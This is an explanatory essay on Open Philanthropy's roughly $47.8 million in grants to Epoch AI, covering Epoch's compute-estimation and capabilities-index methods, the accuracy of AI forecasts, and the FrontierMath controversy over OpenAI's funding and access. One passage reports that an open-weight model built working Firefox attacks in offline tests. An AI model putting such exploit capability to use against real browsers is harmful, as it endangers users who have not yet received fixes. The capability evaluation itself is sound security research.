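# Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch AI and the case for forecasting research

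## Epoch AI and the grants it received

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures and forecasts the development of artificial intelligence. Its staff collect figures on the chips, data, money and computing power that go into AI models, test the finished models' abilities, and project the trends forward. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Between June 2022 and October 2026, the funder made nine grants to Epoch, totaling about $47.8 million. When it published a reason for a grant, it described the grant as part of its work on the dangers of advanced AI.

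People who share the funder's concern disagree about whether such research helps. Better measurement may let governments and safety researchers prepare in time, but it may also help AI companies build stronger systems sooner. The grants are a sensible place to start because they show how much the funder paid and how much of its reasoning it published.

### The funder

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff choose causes and recommend grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. By November 2025 it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

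Donors other than Good Ventures have become more important to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, by its chief executive, Berger (2025), puts their share at about 15 percent of the funds the organization raised or directed in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $200 million from these donors for 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion. The organization meant its new name to signal this shift, since many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same.

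The organization has funded work on AI risk since 2015. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, and warned that misuse or a major accident could cause a global catastrophe. Transformative AI, a term Epoch also uses, means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The early grants went mainly to training programs and young research centers. The sums are now much larger. Technical safety research alone received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Epoch falls under a different team, which handles AI governance and policy. Berger says this team supports "trend-tracking" as well as work on national policy and international coordination.

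### The grantee

Epoch started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on hundreds of machine learning models. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* recounts that they set up an organization to continue the work after their 2022 paper on trends in training compute did well. The seven founders were Jaime Sevilla, who became director, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* set out the organization's aims of supporting AI strategy and improving forecasts of transformative AI, and already named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator.

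Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. In mid-2026 Epoch AI put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimated that the compute used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Much trend research consists of measuring such a rate and asking how long it can last. Small differences in the rate compound quickly. Four more years of fivefold growth would multiply compute by 625, compared with 256 for fourfold growth and about 1,300 for sixfold growth.

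In its first years, Epoch was not a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received and administered money on Epoch's behalf. In early 2025 Epoch began operating as an independent 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity, with its own board of directors. Its legal name is Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc., according to the tax return that Civic Intelligence reproduces. That return, signed in November 2025, uses the short form for small organizations and lists the officers as unpaid. It presumably covers a period before staff and money moved from Rethink Priorities, so the main source on Epoch's finances is Epoch itself.

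### The grants

The dates and amounts below come from Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists donations of $70,000 or more. The purposes come from the same page and, where one exists, the funder's own record. General support is money that the recipient may spend on any of its work.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Funder's public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support | Grant page |
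| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI | Grant page |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support | Grant page |
| April 2024 (February 2025 according to Good Ventures) | $4,132,488 | General support over two years | Grant page |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark | Entry in grants list |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support | None found |
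| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker | None found |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget | None found |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support | None found |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | | |

Almost half of the total came from the last grant. About $44.2 million, or 92 percent of the total, was general support, so the funder has mostly let Epoch decide what to study.

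The largest of the tied grants pays for a tracker of AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, staff estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost from high-resolution satellite images, building permits and their knowledge of how companies build such sites. A site may include several buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of one another, if they share an owner or operator and contain hardware specialized for AI. The smallest tied grant went to FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI had commissioned from Epoch. It scores AI models on a fixed set of very hard mathematics problems.

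Epoch and its funder give different dates for the $4.1 million grant. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the award to February 2025, and Open Philanthropy's grants list included it under the same title among other awards from that month. Epoch dates the grant to April 2024, which fits its accounts better. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and the donations it lists for that year total just under $10 million without the disputed grant. Including it would bring the total above $14 million. Epoch also raised 40 percent more in 2025 than in 2024, which implies that it raised about $7.4 million in 2024. But if the grant belongs to 2025, the only listed donation left for 2024 is $80,000 from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio.

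This does not settle the matter, since a charity can book a multi-year grant in installments. Another possibility is that the funder rewrote the grant for the new corporation after Epoch left its fiscal sponsor in early 2025, but that is conjecture. The choice of date affects how the support appears to have grown, but not its total. On Good Ventures' date, two general support grants worth $12.6 million came within about two months of each other.

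### The reasons the funder gave

The published case for these grants is very short. *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, Open Philanthropy's record of the first grant, describes Epoch in one sentence as an organization that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts transformative AI. A second sentence assigns the grant to the focus area "potential risks from advanced AI." Open Philanthropy published about 60 words on the $6.9 million grant of April 2023. It wrote that Epoch studies trends "to better understand the pace of progress in artificial intelligence" and to help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects. Good Ventures reused that sentence almost unchanged for the $4.1 million grant.

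Open Philanthropy made the small grant of February 2023 for a slightly different reason, to support Epoch's "worldview investigations," the funder's phrase for research on the large, contested questions that shape where its money goes. This wording at least implies a use for the results, but none of the pages explains how knowing the pace of AI would lower the risk from it, so readers have to infer that from the focus area.

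Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published a page on the $8.5 million grant or any of the three 2026 grants. These four grants total $34.6 million, or 72 percent of the money, and the public record of them seems to consist of a few lines on Epoch AI's website. The gap coincides with a change in how the funder reports its grants. In March 2025 Berger wrote that the grants database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture, because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and that the organization might retire it. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving announced that each fund would instead present its own featured grants. It also said that it had once published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, but that this degree of openness "didn't scale well."

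No published document gives a cost-effectiveness estimate for the Epoch grants, lists reservations about them, or reviews what they achieved. The lack of an estimate fits the funder's general practice. For goals such as reducing the probability of global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving considers formal calculations for single grants less illuminating and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Its grantmakers also record predictions about how their grants will turn out, so internal assessments of Epoch may well exist, but outsiders cannot check them.

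Berger's review of 2024 contains the nearest thing to a public verdict. In it, Berger expresses pride in Epoch's growing recognition and cites praise in *The New York Times* for its "much-needed rigor and empiricism." Berger adds that researchers with philanthropic funding "can make a big difference" in tracking and forecasting AI progress. The passage is evidence of the funder's confidence and of Epoch's reputation, but hardly an evaluation of whether the work has made anyone safer.

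### The separate forecasting program

Open Philanthropy classed all five of the Epoch grants it documented under AI risk rather than forecasting. It launched its forecasting program in 2024, two years after its first grant to Epoch. The 2026 grants presumably came from Navigating Transformative AI, the fund that succeeded the AI risk program, although no public record confirms this.

The two programs also focused on different kinds of forecasting. Epoch mainly extrapolates trends. The newer program supported prediction platforms, forecasting tournaments and research on methods. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting, the program's staff asked mainly for "judgmental" forecasts, in which people or AI models assign probabilities to events that statistical models and trend extrapolation cannot easily handle.

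In that request, Open Philanthropy discussed the danger that its grants might speed up AI capabilities (what AI systems can do), for example by producing useful training data or by encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged that the net effect was more likely to be good, partly because the sums were modest and the focus was on applications rather than on basic improvements to models. It had planned to spend $8 million to $10 million. It published no comparable discussion for Epoch, which has received several times that amount.

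Coefficient Giving announced on February 25, 2026 that it was winding down the forecasting program and would fund fewer proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since March 30, though Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds. The closure did not hurt Epoch, which received its largest grant about seven months later.

### How Epoch grew

According to its 2025 impact report (Epoch AI, 2026), Epoch spent $5 million that year, 70 percent more than in 2024, and had 21 full-time staff. It also reported 987,000 active website users, 4.3 times as many as in 2024. Its income was about twice its spending. Open Philanthropy's two grants on Epoch's list for 2025 total $8.5 million, roughly five-sixths of that income if Epoch booked them in full that year.

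Epoch's work changed in kind as well as scale. It became known for long papers, but in 2025 it published 14 reports and papers, 30 percent fewer than in 2024. The number of "data insights," short analyses built around one chart, rose to 38, and its newsletter went from about four issues to 40. Epoch also released four new data explorers, databases that visitors can search and plot. One covers clusters of AI chips and another covers the largest data centers.

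Epoch devoted a growing share of its effort to benchmarks. Its page of test scores for leading models was the most visited on its site in 2025. That October it introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and combines a model's results on at least four of them into a single score. It also completed a harder tier of FrontierMath with 50 research-level problems. Epoch ran a contest to learn how well people do on FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath competition*. Participants worked for four and a half hours and competed for a prize pool of $10,000.

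Some of this work closely matches the wording of the grant pages. GATE, an economic model Epoch released in 2025, simulates how investment in AI hardware and research could lead to more automation, higher output and further investment, so it is research on "economic impacts". The benchmarks fit the stated purpose less directly, by providing test scores as one way to measure the pace of progress, but general support can fund both kinds of work.

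Epoch has not published a budget for 2026. In January it was seeking $3 million for a more ambitious version of its plans, and thought it could make good use of another $10 million. By August it had about 30 people and planned to roughly double, according to *Expression of Interest*, a listing on the job site Fast AI Jobs. A PCDN job advertisement for a head of people likewise mentions building systems for an organization "twice our current size."

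Given these plans, the October 2026 grant of $22.7 million looks more like money for expansion than a renewal at the old size. In 2025 Epoch spent about $240,000 per full-time employee. At that rate, a staff of 60 would cost about $14 million a year, and the grant would last about 19 months. It would support the present staff of 30 for more than three years. These are rough estimates, because spending per employee may change and the length of the grant is not public.

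Other donors have given much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term survival of humanity, gave $646,000 in two grants in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety work, gave $600,000 in January 2025. In the same month, Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark. The listed donations from outside Coefficient Giving total about $2.2 million, excluding a grant from Schmidt Sciences whose amount Epoch does not state. Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96 percent of the donations with stated amounts.

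Epoch also earns money from commissioned work. It carried out 13 research projects and consultations for clients in 2025, and its clients include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the EU AI Office and several investment firms. It does not publish what each client pays.

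## The case that measuring AI progress makes it safer

Most of the reasoning missing from the grant records comes from Epoch and the people who use its work. They argue that the right response to advanced AI depends on when it arrives and how capable it is. A safety technique that takes ten years to develop is of little use if dangerous systems are three years away. If they are thirty years away, a funder might do better to train students than to pay for emergency work. Epoch's 2022 founding statement described when and how transformative AI will arrive as "core questions" for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers.

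These dates depend on things researchers can count, such as chips, money, data and the efficiency of training methods. AI companies know their own figures but have little reason to publish them because they compete with one another. Grok 4, a 2025 model, still held Epoch AI's record for training compute in mid-2026. Developers have released much stronger models since Grok 4, so the record probably reflects missing disclosures more than a pause in growth.

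Outsiders therefore have to estimate, and the last step of the argument is that one trusted public source does this better than many partisan ones. An advocacy group could make the same estimates, but its opponents would have reason to doubt them. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that it was "highly trusted by all camps," at least in federal policy circles in Washington.

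The March 2025 review in which Berger praised Epoch also gives an example of how misjudging the pace of AI progress can delay spending on safety. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had expanded its spending on technical safety too slowly. The reasons included difficulty in hiring and disappointment with earlier grants. On the second, Berger conceded that the organization "didn't update fast enough" on how AI progress was making such research more valuable.

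### Estimating training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate training compute. One is to count the operations. For every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, each of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which brings the total to six:

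training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The tutorial *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* applies this to a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. The result is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers often keep those two numbers secret. The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100 percent because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose an outsider knew only that a developer had run 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips for 44 days. Each chip can perform up to 4.59 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at 40 percent utilization the estimate is again about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical range for large runs, which would put the total between 4.7 × 10²⁴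 and 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When a developer does not report utilization, Epoch's staff infer it from comparable models of the same period.

Errors of this size can have legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### From estimates to forecasts

To find a growth rate, researchers plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fit a straight line. A constant slope means that compute multiplies by the same factor every year. Epoch's researchers estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means they draw many random samples from their data, fit the line to each and see how much the slopes vary. In one check, Epoch AI estimated separate trends for the components of training compute and multiplied them together. The product did not differ significantly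 from the trend it had estimated directly.

A recent example is Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year takes ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years to grow *k*-fold. The table applies this formula to Epoch's figure and to slightly lower and higher growth rates, which are included for comparison and are not Epoch's error range.

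| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 3.3 years | 32-fold |
| 2.5× | 9 months | 2.5 years | 98-fold |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 243-fold |

The formula assumes that the trend continues. Growth in quarterly sales had already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown. These signs were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia reports sales of its next generation of chips.

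New capacity is also easy to confuse with total capacity. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. That can be consistent with additions growing at 2.5 times a year, but if additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total must eventually fall toward it.

Epoch's researchers also look for limits that could break a trend. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the data available by 2030 would allow training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The upper figure is more than 3,000 times the lower. Yet if training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they would reach the lower limit in about three years and the upper one in about eight, so this large uncertainty about the limit shifts the date by only about five years. Errors in the growth rate itself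 would affect the date much more.

### One scale for many models

Compute is an input, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to measure the result. Comparing models over several years is hard because they take different tests, and developers stop using a benchmark once most models pass it. Epoch based the index on a method it worked out with researchers at Google DeepMind. The method gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

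score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73 percent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. Near the top, large differences in ability barely change the score, so the index needs new and harder benchmarks.

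In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch has estimated that the best scores rose by about 8 points a year before an acceleration in 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. At the later rate, a five-point gap is about four months of progress. Epoch had also just changed its statistical method. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new method gives better-justified margins of error and lets Epoch attach probabilities to comparisons, such as a 72 percent chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

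The index still depends on technical choices. No finite ability produces a perfect score on the curve above, so an analyst has to replace 100 percent with a slightly lower value. Tim H (2026) found that the choice of value affects the results, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), a study of AI prices, points to a more serious problem. Zhu built a scale similar to the ECI, then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that test questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but the distances between them shifted enough to move the estimated yearly change in quality-adjusted prices by 0.49 log points, which is large next to the main estimate of a 0.73-point fall. Zhu did not test the ECI itself, but anyone who uses it to measure the speed of progress relies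 on the distances between models.

### Who uses the figures

One such user is the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its researcher Eli Lifland told Epoch AI that the group had used the ECI to work out the recent rate of software progress, which it fed into its model of AI timelines.

The funder also uses Epoch's work. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, called AI timelines a "key crux" of its AI grantmaking strategy, meaning a question whose answer could change the strategy, and said Epoch's reports had often supplied parameter values for an updated analysis of those timelines. This use was the purpose of the small 2023 "worldview investigations" grant, and it is the clearest documented route from Epoch's research to a decision about AI risk. Coefficient Giving is therefore partly paying for research it needs itself.

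There is less evidence on governments. Epoch reports paid consultations for the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, and briefings for members of the US Congress, congressional staff and British officials. It does not report what any of them did differently afterward. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center said the group relied heavily on Epoch's database of chip clusters for a report on Germany's compute strategy, and that the report then informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

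Epoch collected all these testimonials itself by asking people in regular contact with it how its research had supported their work, and it published a selection of the answers. This is a good way to find users, but it would miss anyone who read the reports and changed nothing as a result.

### The lesson of biological anchors

Open Philanthropy was forecasting AI before it funded Epoch. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff and now on Epoch's board, produced the best-known AI forecast of the time. Cotra made several guesses at how much compute human-level AI would need, based on "biological anchors" such as the processing power of the human brain. Cotra then estimated when developers could afford that much, given trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for the same result. The median estimate was about 2053.

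Cotra's forecast now looks much too late. Scott Alexander's post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected "effective compute," the product of hardware growth and algorithmic progress, to grow 3.6 times a year, but Epoch's later data put it at 10.7 times. She was close on spending and chip prices, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the actual figure was about 200 percent. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the two growth rates. A trillionfold increase in effective compute, roughly what Alexander has in mind, takes about 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at Epoch's.

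Cotra had admitted to "very little research" on algorithmic progress, the forecast's weak spot. The estimate came mainly from one study of six image-recognition models, and Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure the trend. So the forecast failed largely because it lacked the kind of data Epoch now collects. Alexander reports that a later analyst, John Crox, put Epoch's numbers into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, who also sits on Epoch's board. The predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030.

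This is weaker support than it seems, because the new date matches current opinion and nobody yet knows whether that opinion is right. Better data would not have fixed the model's overconfidence. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founders, criticized it for treating uncertain quantities as single fixed values.

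Algorithmic progress is also still hard to measure. According to Alexander, estimates differ by a factor of ten depending on whether researchers look at easy or hard tasks. The estimates can also mislead if developers save their best algorithms for their largest models, because some of the algorithmic improvement will then look like the effect of more compute. On balance, the episode is a good argument for measuring the inputs, but it is also a reason to distrust any single date forecast from them.

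### How accurate the forecasts have been

More recent forecasts have tended to err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

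These results support the case for Epoch's work by showing how badly people judge the pace of AI without help. But they also weaken it, because Epoch's figures were free to read throughout and most forecasters were still wrong. Todd's explanation for getting forecasts wrong suggests why. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd's forecasts improved when Todd stopped doing this, though this is one person's review of a handful of predictions.

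People who follow the trends closely can also overestimate how fast AI will progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. They raised this figure to about 75 percent in July 2026.

Epoch's own record is mixed. One of its researchers estimated that a query to GPT-4o used less energy than a light bulb does in five minutes, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later gave a similar figure. One of Epoch's forecasts has held up less well than this measurement of current energy use. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggested that the exceptional growth in capabilities "could soon slow down" because companies would run short of compute for training models to reason. Eleven months later, Bogaart and colleagues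 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the trend for reasoning models. The forecast was hedged, but so far it has been wrong.

An older forecast, from August 2022, concerns how long a training run can last. Epoch reasoned that developers with a fixed deadline should not start too early, because waiting gives them better hardware and algorithms. If compute per dollar improves at a continuous rate *r*, a run of length *L* yields compute proportional to *L* × e^(−*rL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. With efficiency doubling every year, the best length is about 17 months. Epoch assumed that developers care only about compute per dollar, but they also want to finish quickly. The forecast hardly counts as a success, because *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* challenges it with data.

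### Whether better forecasts change decisions

Even an accurate forecast doesn't help someone who would do the same thing anyway. A funder might support the same safety researchers whether human-level AI was due in 2030 or 2036. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch's research since 2022, but according to Berger it still reacted too slowly. Berger also observed that governments were less interested in AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, although AI was advancing quickly and visibly. In both cases, more information about the pace of AI might have changed little.

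The best reply is that some large decisions do depend on dates. In March 2025 Berger called it a "central (and open)" question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster as timelines shortened. Money saved for 2040 will do little good if the critical years are 2028 to 2032. The funder's spending on technical safety more than tripled in 2025, although no published document attributes the increase to Epoch.

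Some of Epoch's findings are useful without any forecast. It found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A regulator who restricts a dangerous capability in the leading models therefore has perhaps a year before that capability is widely available. In offline tests in 2026, Epoch's researchers had an open-weight model build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model used published security fixes that had not yet reached users, which gives browser makers a reason to deliver their fixes faster.

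Such research can also be worth its cost without changing many decisions. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, when its main funder put $157 million into technical safety. If Epoch's work made that $157 million just over 3 percent more effective, it was worth its cost. Nobody has measured whether it did, and this calculation leaves out any harm done if Epoch's figures help companies build stronger systems sooner.

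## The case that Epoch's work speeds AI up

Epoch AI acknowledges on its funding page that many of its projects "may help advance the state of the art in artificial intelligence." Its examples include its mathematics benchmark and its studies of what could limit AI's growth. It says it takes on such projects because of what the public learns from them.

Epoch's work could speed AI up in three ways. Its benchmarks give developers a target. Its research on scaling can show companies and their investors where to spend. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies. Most of the public criticism has been about FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch built for OpenAI and also uses to test OpenAI's models.

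### The FrontierMath contract

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version, and OpenAI supplied the money and some technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

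The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed agreements to keep them confidential. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly. Epoch asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it presented its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25 percent of the problems, compared with 2 percent for the best earlier models. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

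In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the arrangement and reported that Epoch had not told the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, apologized in reply and wrote that openness with the mathematicians should have been a non-negotiable part of the deal. The contract limited what Epoch could disclose, but Epoch later acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that many of them did not know.

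Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but this agreement was only verbal. He cited a further safeguard, a holdout set of problems kept from OpenAI so that Epoch could check the company's scores independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that this set was still in development, and Epoch's clarification described 50 problems that it was "finalizing." OpenAI would own these too, and would see the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced the 25 percent score, nobody could check it on problems the company had never seen.

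Independent checks soon proved useful. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that OpenAI had reported 32 percent for o3-mini, while Epoch had measured 11 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests innocent reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have given its models better tools or more computing time, and it used a different selection of problems.

Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Rute (2025), writing on a mathematicians' forum, said Epoch had made "a huge mistake" but thought the critics were too harsh, because until recently most benchmarks were public and any company could train on them. That is a fair point about contamination, but a public benchmark gives no company an advantage over its rivals, and the people who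 write it know that AI companies can read it.

### Steering without training

Even some critics doubted that OpenAI would train on the problems, because a company learns nothing from a test its model has memorized. But a test can help a developer who never trains on it. Much of AI research is trying many small changes and keeping the ones that work. A company that has the questions and answers can score each variant as often as it likes. A very hard test is especially useful because it can still show which variants are better when all of them pass the easier tests. If only Epoch could run the test, and ran it only on finished models, the company would get one result per release.

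*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post from early 2025, describes a more specific use. Developers can improve a reasoning model by using a second model to grade each step of its arguments, and FrontierMath's solutions would be good for checking the grader. The post does not claim that OpenAI did this, only that a promise not to train on FrontierMath would not prevent it.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that FrontierMath had guided the development of o1 or o3 in any way. McAleese said the company downloaded the problems long after it had frozen the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. Outsiders cannot verify this, and the denial does not cover later models.

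The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI could have built a similar test itself. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* puts the mathematicians' pay at roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, the fees for 300 problems total $90,000 to $300,000, which is very little for OpenAI even if staff and reviewers cost several times as much. When a commenter asked how much longer OpenAI would have needed without Epoch, the post's author answered "not much," assuming mathematicians were equally willing to work for OpenAI.

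Some contributors may not have been willing to help if they had known that OpenAI was the sponsor. One, who also does research on AI safety, guessed this early on and drafted an email withdrawing from the project, but never sent it. Epoch's reputation as a nonprofit and its silence about the sponsor may have brought OpenAI some help that it could not have hired under its own name. But OpenAI could probably have found other mathematicians, so this is a stronger reason to criticize Epoch's honesty than to think Epoch sped AI up.

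### What the scores reveal

OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, the harder set of 50 problems. Two are public, OpenAI has the questions and answers to 28, and Epoch withholds the other 20. This split allows a small check for memorization. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs. These were five of the 20 that Epoch withholds (25 percent) and three of the 28 that OpenAI has (11 percent). The sample is too small to conclude much from, but the results don't suggest that the model had memorized answers.

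A holdout set guards against an inflated score, but it does not limit how much the test helps the developer. If OpenAI had used the visible problems to pick better training methods, the resulting model would also do better on the hidden ones, so the check would not detect this use.

The benchmark contained many mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch had once estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correction. A new version, released on June 12, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch's clients include OpenAI, for a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" that is presumably this review.

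So many errors would have made the old version a poor guide for choosing between two nearly equal variants. They also make older scores hard to compare with newer ones, since a model could lose points for correct answers. By January 2026, all models combined had solved only 17 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's score as 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 remaining unpublished problems. The corrected test was thus nearly solved within about three months, so it can hardly guide further progress at the frontier.

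Anthropic took the lead in June although OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark, so a rival evidently did not need whatever OpenAI gained from that access.

Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics in September but trailed Anthropic's best model on software engineering, and that Claude models have tended to be weaker at mathematics than their general ability would suggest. FrontierMath could have caused this pattern by steering OpenAI toward mathematics, but OpenAI could also have cared more about mathematics all along, which would also explain why it paid for the benchmark.

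### The $70,000 grant

Open Philanthropy made its $70,000 grant for FrontierMath two months after the dispute over OpenAI's role. The money appears to have paid for Epoch's contest to set a human baseline for the models' scores, since Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* thanks Open Philanthropy for funding it.

At MIT, eight teams totaling about 40 mathematics students and specialists tackled 23 problems with internet access. The average team solved 19 percent, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22 percent. Counting every problem that at least one team solved, the teams reached 35 percent. No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, and the competition used a harder mix of problems than the full benchmark. After adjusting for this, Epoch estimated the human baseline on the full benchmark at between 30 and 50 percent, but had doubts about the adjustment.

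The advertised prizes and fees would come to about $16,000, less than a quarter of the grant. The rest may have gone to staff time and other costs, but neither party seems to have published a breakdown.

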